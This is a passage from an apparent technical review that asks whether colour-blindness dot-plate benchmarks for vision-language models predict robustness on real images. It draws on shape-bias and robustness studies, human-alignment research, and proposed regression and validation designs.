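Between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the RealWorldQA score rose by 1.8 points and the BabyVision score by 36.8, so anyone relying on RealWorldQA alone would have missed nearly all of this change. The two benchmarks still ranked the four models in almost the same order, with only the top two swapped, which makes RealWorldQA a fair guide to which model was better, though a poor guide to the size of the difference. Four models are too few to generalise from, and a developer reported these results for its own product.

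The reason for the rise is also unclear. The Qwen team may have improved the model's vision generally, or trained it on similar puzzles.

### How a regression could settle it

None of these teams reports scores for the same models on dot plates, corrupted photographs and natural camouflage. ChromouVQA and VLM-RobustBench have no models in common. The plates have exposed failures that their own clean controls didn't, at least in models from 2024 and 2025, but it remains unproven whether they expose any that the newer tests with photographs miss. The correlation of 0.48 isn't enough to settle this because silhouette scores are only one of the existing measures that might predict performance on plates.

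A regression would be the standard way to find out. Researchers would give a few dozen current models all the tests and fit an equation such as

plate score = a + b × clean control + c × ordinary benchmark + d × corruption score

The fitting procedure sets a, b, c and d to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual plate scores. Suppose the equation predicts 40% for two models, but one scores 60% and the other 20%. The differences, +20 and −20 points, are called residuals. They contain whatever the plates measure that the other tests don't. If the residuals were all close to zero, developers could stop using the plates.

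A model's plate score could differ from the score predicted by its ordinary benchmark results because of random error or because its developer trained it on dot plates, so large differences, or residuals, wouldn't be enough to show that the plates are useful. Researchers can check for random error by splitting the plates into two halves and calculating residuals for each. If the residuals aren't just random error, a model that does better than predicted on one half should also do so on the other. To find out whether the plates add useful information, researchers would need a separate outcome, such as accuracy on photographs of crowded shelves. They would predict it once from the existing benchmark scores and once with the plate score added. The plates have incremental validity if adding their score makes the prediction more accurate for models that weren't used in the fitting.

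Researchers need to test the equation on new models because a regression can fit a small group by chance. Three predictors unrelated to the outcome will still explain, on average, 3/(n − 1) of the variation among n models. For ChromouVQA's 15 untrained models, that would be 3/14, or about 21%. Researchers should also leave out whole model families at a time, because predicting one Qwen model's result is easier if the equation was fitted to three others.

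The plates need to be of medium difficulty. If nearly every model scores close to zero, as most did at recognising hidden figures in ChromouVQA, or close to 100% after training, the scores vary too little to predict anything. Researchers could use Zhang and colleagues' adjustable generator to make plates that spread current models' scores between those extremes.

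## Do the scores predict how models cope with real images?

Dot-plate benchmark designers say the plates matter for tumour detection, aviation and security, but they report no measurements on images from any of these areas.

### What the designers claim

Ling and colleagues write that the difficulty of Ishihara-style colours "can generalize to other high-stakes domains". They mention colour-coded pathology slides, on which doctors look for tumours, and security settings where camouflage prevents recognition. They cite other research on both subjects, but they tested models only on generated plates and clean controls.

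Zhang and colleagues motivate their camouflage benchmark with cockpit displays and warning icons that appear against patterned or similarly coloured backgrounds. They assert that current VLMs often misidentify or overlook these signals. But their test images are all silhouettes or camouflaged versions of them, so they provide no evidence about cockpits.

*HueManity* makes the strongest claim, calling the reading of its plates "a direct proxy" for coping with clutter, partly hidden objects and changing light. Its examples are text seen through a rainy window and a crumpled, faded receipt. This benchmark, too, contains only dot images and the clean masks behind them.

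The receipt claim has some basis, since faded print and dot plates both make characters hard to separate from their background. But a faded letter is still a continuous stroke, and the letters around it help a reader guess it, whereas a 26 hidden in a plate is made of separate dots and has no surrounding text.

*HueManity*'s results give some reason to doubt that plate scores predict how models cope with real images. The best of its nine VLMs, GPT-4.1 from 2025, read every clean two-digit number but only 33.6% of the numbers on plates. A ResNet-50 read 96.5% after training on 2,000 plates. It scored high because it was trained on this one format, and it can only name two characters at a time, so it couldn't transcribe a receipt.

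The VLMs' ranking on the plates is odd too. LLaVA-v1.6-13B read 8.1% of the numbers on plates and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 0.4%, but on clean strings that mixed letters and digits, LLaVA read 31.8% and Claude 82.2%. Anyone who needed a model to read receipts would choose Claude. Across all nine VLMs, the rank correlation between these two scores works out at −0.17. This isn't evidence of an inverse relationship, because there are only nine models and most scored near zero on the plates. Reading clean strings is also different from reading receipts. Still, a proxy for reading difficult text should favour models that read easy text well.

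Gao and colleagues found that training the encoder was essential for hidden figures but not for ordinary text reading, and they conclude that pre-training already covers the ordinary tasks. If so, the weakness that makes models fail the plates probably isn't what limits ordinary text reading, though text behind a wet window might be more like the plates.

### What the plates predict about people

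People who would fail the plates can function well without knowing they have a red-green deficiency, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, and most doctors don't include colour vision in routine screening. Doctors who suspect a deficiency caused by disease may start with the plates and use more sophisticated tests if the result is positive. The military also uses more specialised tests.

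The usual cut-offs limit what the plates can predict about severity, because a man with a slightly altered pigment and a man with no L cones can both be classed as deficient. An employer who needs to know whether someone can read coloured signals therefore learns more from a lantern test.

Jane Edmond, an ophthalmologist quoted by the Academy, tells of children who went picking wild strawberries. The daughters brought back ripe berries, and the toddler son brought back mostly brown leaves. Their father knew that colour blindness ran in the family, tested the boy and found that he had it. This is an anecdote, and the boy was tested after the failure, so the test didn't predict it. But the story suggests that we should expect a connection between test results and performance in tasks that depend mainly on colour.

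Real images often offer more cues than the plates do. A bottle on a crowded shelf has edges, a label and a familiar outline, so a model that can't make out a figure in coloured dots may still find the bottle easily. The plates would be more likely to predict performance on images where only hue separates the target from its surroundings, such as colour-coded maps and perhaps some stained microscope slides.

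### Shape preference as a precedent

Another measure borrowed from human perception is the shape share from the cue-conflict experiment with the elephant-skinned cat. Researchers have spent years checking whether it predicts robustness. Geirhos and colleagues had a plausible reason to expect a link. Rain, snow and noise easily disturb an object's texture but leave its outline fairly stable, so a network that relies on outlines should cope better.

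Their first results agreed with this. Training a ResNet-50 on both photographs and painted versions of them cut its error score on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs, from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. However, the network with the 81% shape share was trained only on painted images. It scored 70.6 in object detection, compared with 70.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 74.0 for the one trained on both kinds of image, so a strong shape preference alone evidently didn't help with detection.

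Painting the training images makes texture useless as a clue and also exposes the network to far more varied images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects by training networks on edge maps, which are line drawings extracted from photographs. Edge maps remove texture without adding variety of style.

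The team used 20 ImageNet categories and a small network, ResNet18. All versions except the one trained on plain photographs had a second stage of training that included such photographs. Every version reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each version classified by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy over 15 corruptions at five strengths.

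| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Painted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Painted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then painted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Painted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave more shape answers than the one trained on painted photographs, but its accuracy on corrupted images was more than 15 points lower. The most robust network gave the second-fewest shape answers. All four networks whose training included painted images were more robust than the two whose training didn't. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' conclusion that variety of style produced the robustness and that shape preference was a by-product.

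Another of their experiments shows how little may need to change. They kept the network trained on photographs almost entirely frozen and adjusted only the settings that rescale its internal signals, using blurred images. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network had apparently already learned features that survive blur but gave them little weight. (The team trained on the same corruption it tested, so this is a diagnosis rather than a practical remedy.)

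Later studies found that the answer also depends on how the images are changed. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), models with a higher shape share usually did better on changes of style and worse on noise, so one score can't predict both well.

### Holding general ability constant

A borrowed measure can also seem to predict robustness because better models tend to do better on most tests. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) partly controlled for this by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. Shape share fell as ordinary ImageNet accuracy rose. Among networks without adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist computed attacks, shape share correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and similar images, but not with accuracy on the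 study's robustness benchmarks, which included corrupted photographs. Among networks with adversarial training, those with a shape share of about 50% did best on sketches and under attack.

Ordinary accuracy was a much better guide. Its average correlation with the other benchmarks was 0.79, excluding one set of painted images and the attacks. A newer set of corrupted photographs did slightly better, at 0.83. Any borrowed test should be compared with these predictors, which are easy to obtain.

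Figures in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) show how misleading a simple correlation can be when architectures differ. For ten networks, from VGG11 to Swin L, shape share has a rank correlation of 0.82 with average robustness to contrast changes, filtering and noise. Accuracy on ordinary images has a correlation of 0.87 with robustness and 0.90 with shape share. A partial correlation estimates what is left of the first relationship once accuracy is held constant:

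partial r = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between shape share and robustness, and r₂ and r₃ are the correlations of accuracy with shape share and with robustness. The result is about 0.17. This is a new calculation on only ten networks, so the exact value means little, but controlling for accuracy can remove nearly all of a high correlation. The same objection would apply to a study that found a correlation of 0.82 between plate scores and accuracy on damaged receipts.

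The shape share may be a flawed measure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that the mixed images spread texture across both object and background, and that people answered by clicking on outline icons. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62%.

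They also found that models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. The reliance on colour in medical images gives the pathology claim some plausibility. But because the cues differ between fields, one plate score is unlikely to predict performance on slides, street scenes and receipts alike.

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), VLMs had shape shares between 52.9% and 73.8% when they answered questions about the images, well above the early networks' shares but below people's. These VLMs are now old, and their shape shares alone don't show how robust they were.

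### Do more human-like models cope better?

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) provides the best evidence that resembling people can help models. People had repeatedly picked the odd one out of three pictures of objects. The researchers adjusted a vision model to reproduce these choices, used it to judge a much larger set of images, and trained other models on its judgements. Before this training, one model represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it represented them as more similar to other animals.

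Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, then rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. When the models had only one labelled example per category to learn from, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Each model served as its own baseline, so differences in ability between models can't explain these gains. But the human judgements were about what objects mean and how they are related. Making a model agree with people that lizards belong with animals is very different from making it read the dots in a colour-blindness plate or misjudge the Müller-Lyer lines.

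Broader measures of human-likeness predict less. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 models on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks, then attacked the models with computed changes to the image pixels. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under stronger ones.

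Some individual benchmarks were much better predictors, and shape scores from cue-conflict images were among the strongest positive ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gavrikov and Keuper, because Hoak's models varied in architecture as well as training, and computed attacks are a different problem from clutter.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) offers a more favourable case. It trained networks on images modelled on the development of human sight. These networks grouped pictures from the IllusionBench set by abstract shape, while an ordinary network and one trained to resist attacks grouped them mainly by scene. Mummadi and colleagues' objection still needs an answer, since the training changes both the variety of the images and the network's preference for shape.

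Changes that make a model more accurate can also make it less human-like. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), models matched people's judgements of distorted pictures less closely when they were larger, trained for longer or trained on more heavily altered images. All three changes are standard ways to improve classification, so a developer who optimised for human-likeness might have to give up some accuracy.

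Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether classifiers that resist attacks sort images as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two such classifiers confidently disagreed (for example, one answered "lion" and the other "race car"), and sixty people chose between the two answers. The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched those choices about 86% of the time.

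The average agreement with people across the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because on every image one classifier gave one of the two answers and another gave the other, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them. It is more informative that none of the four stood out as more human-like. A fairer figure comes from 17 other attack-resistant classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robustness to attacks and human-like answers are related, but neither is a reliable measure of the other.

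### The study that would measure the link

A robustness measure can be tested against real tasks. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) assigns each image a robustness value and shows that this value can predict how well two kinds of classifier and a depth estimator handle altered versions of the image. A plate score, however, would have to predict which models will have trouble rather than which images will cause it.

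For the receipt claim, researchers could photograph several hundred receipts when fresh and again after crumpling and fading them, then ask many VLMs for the total on each. They would count how often each model fails to read a total that it could read on the fresh receipt. They would then correlate this failure rate with the model's drop in accuracy from clean controls to plates, controlling for accuracy on ordinary image benchmarks. The pathology claim needs the same design, using slides with confirmed diagnoses and only models that can diagnose clear slides. For illusions, researchers could test whether accuracy on altered figures, where memory doesn't help, predicts how well models read lengths off charts with distracting lines.

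Finding enough independent models is a serious obstacle. Researchers need about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 86 for a partial correlation of 0.3. Models that share a vision encoder aren't really independent. Researchers should also choose the real-image task in advance, because if they try receipts, slides, road signs and shelves, they will probably find a correlation with at least one of them.

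An experiment could use fewer models. Researchers would train one copy of each of several open VLMs on dot plates and another on an equal number of unrelated images, then test both copies on the damaged receipts. Gains from such training have so far transferred poorly to other visual styles, so the plate-trained copies might read nearly every plate but no more receipts than before.
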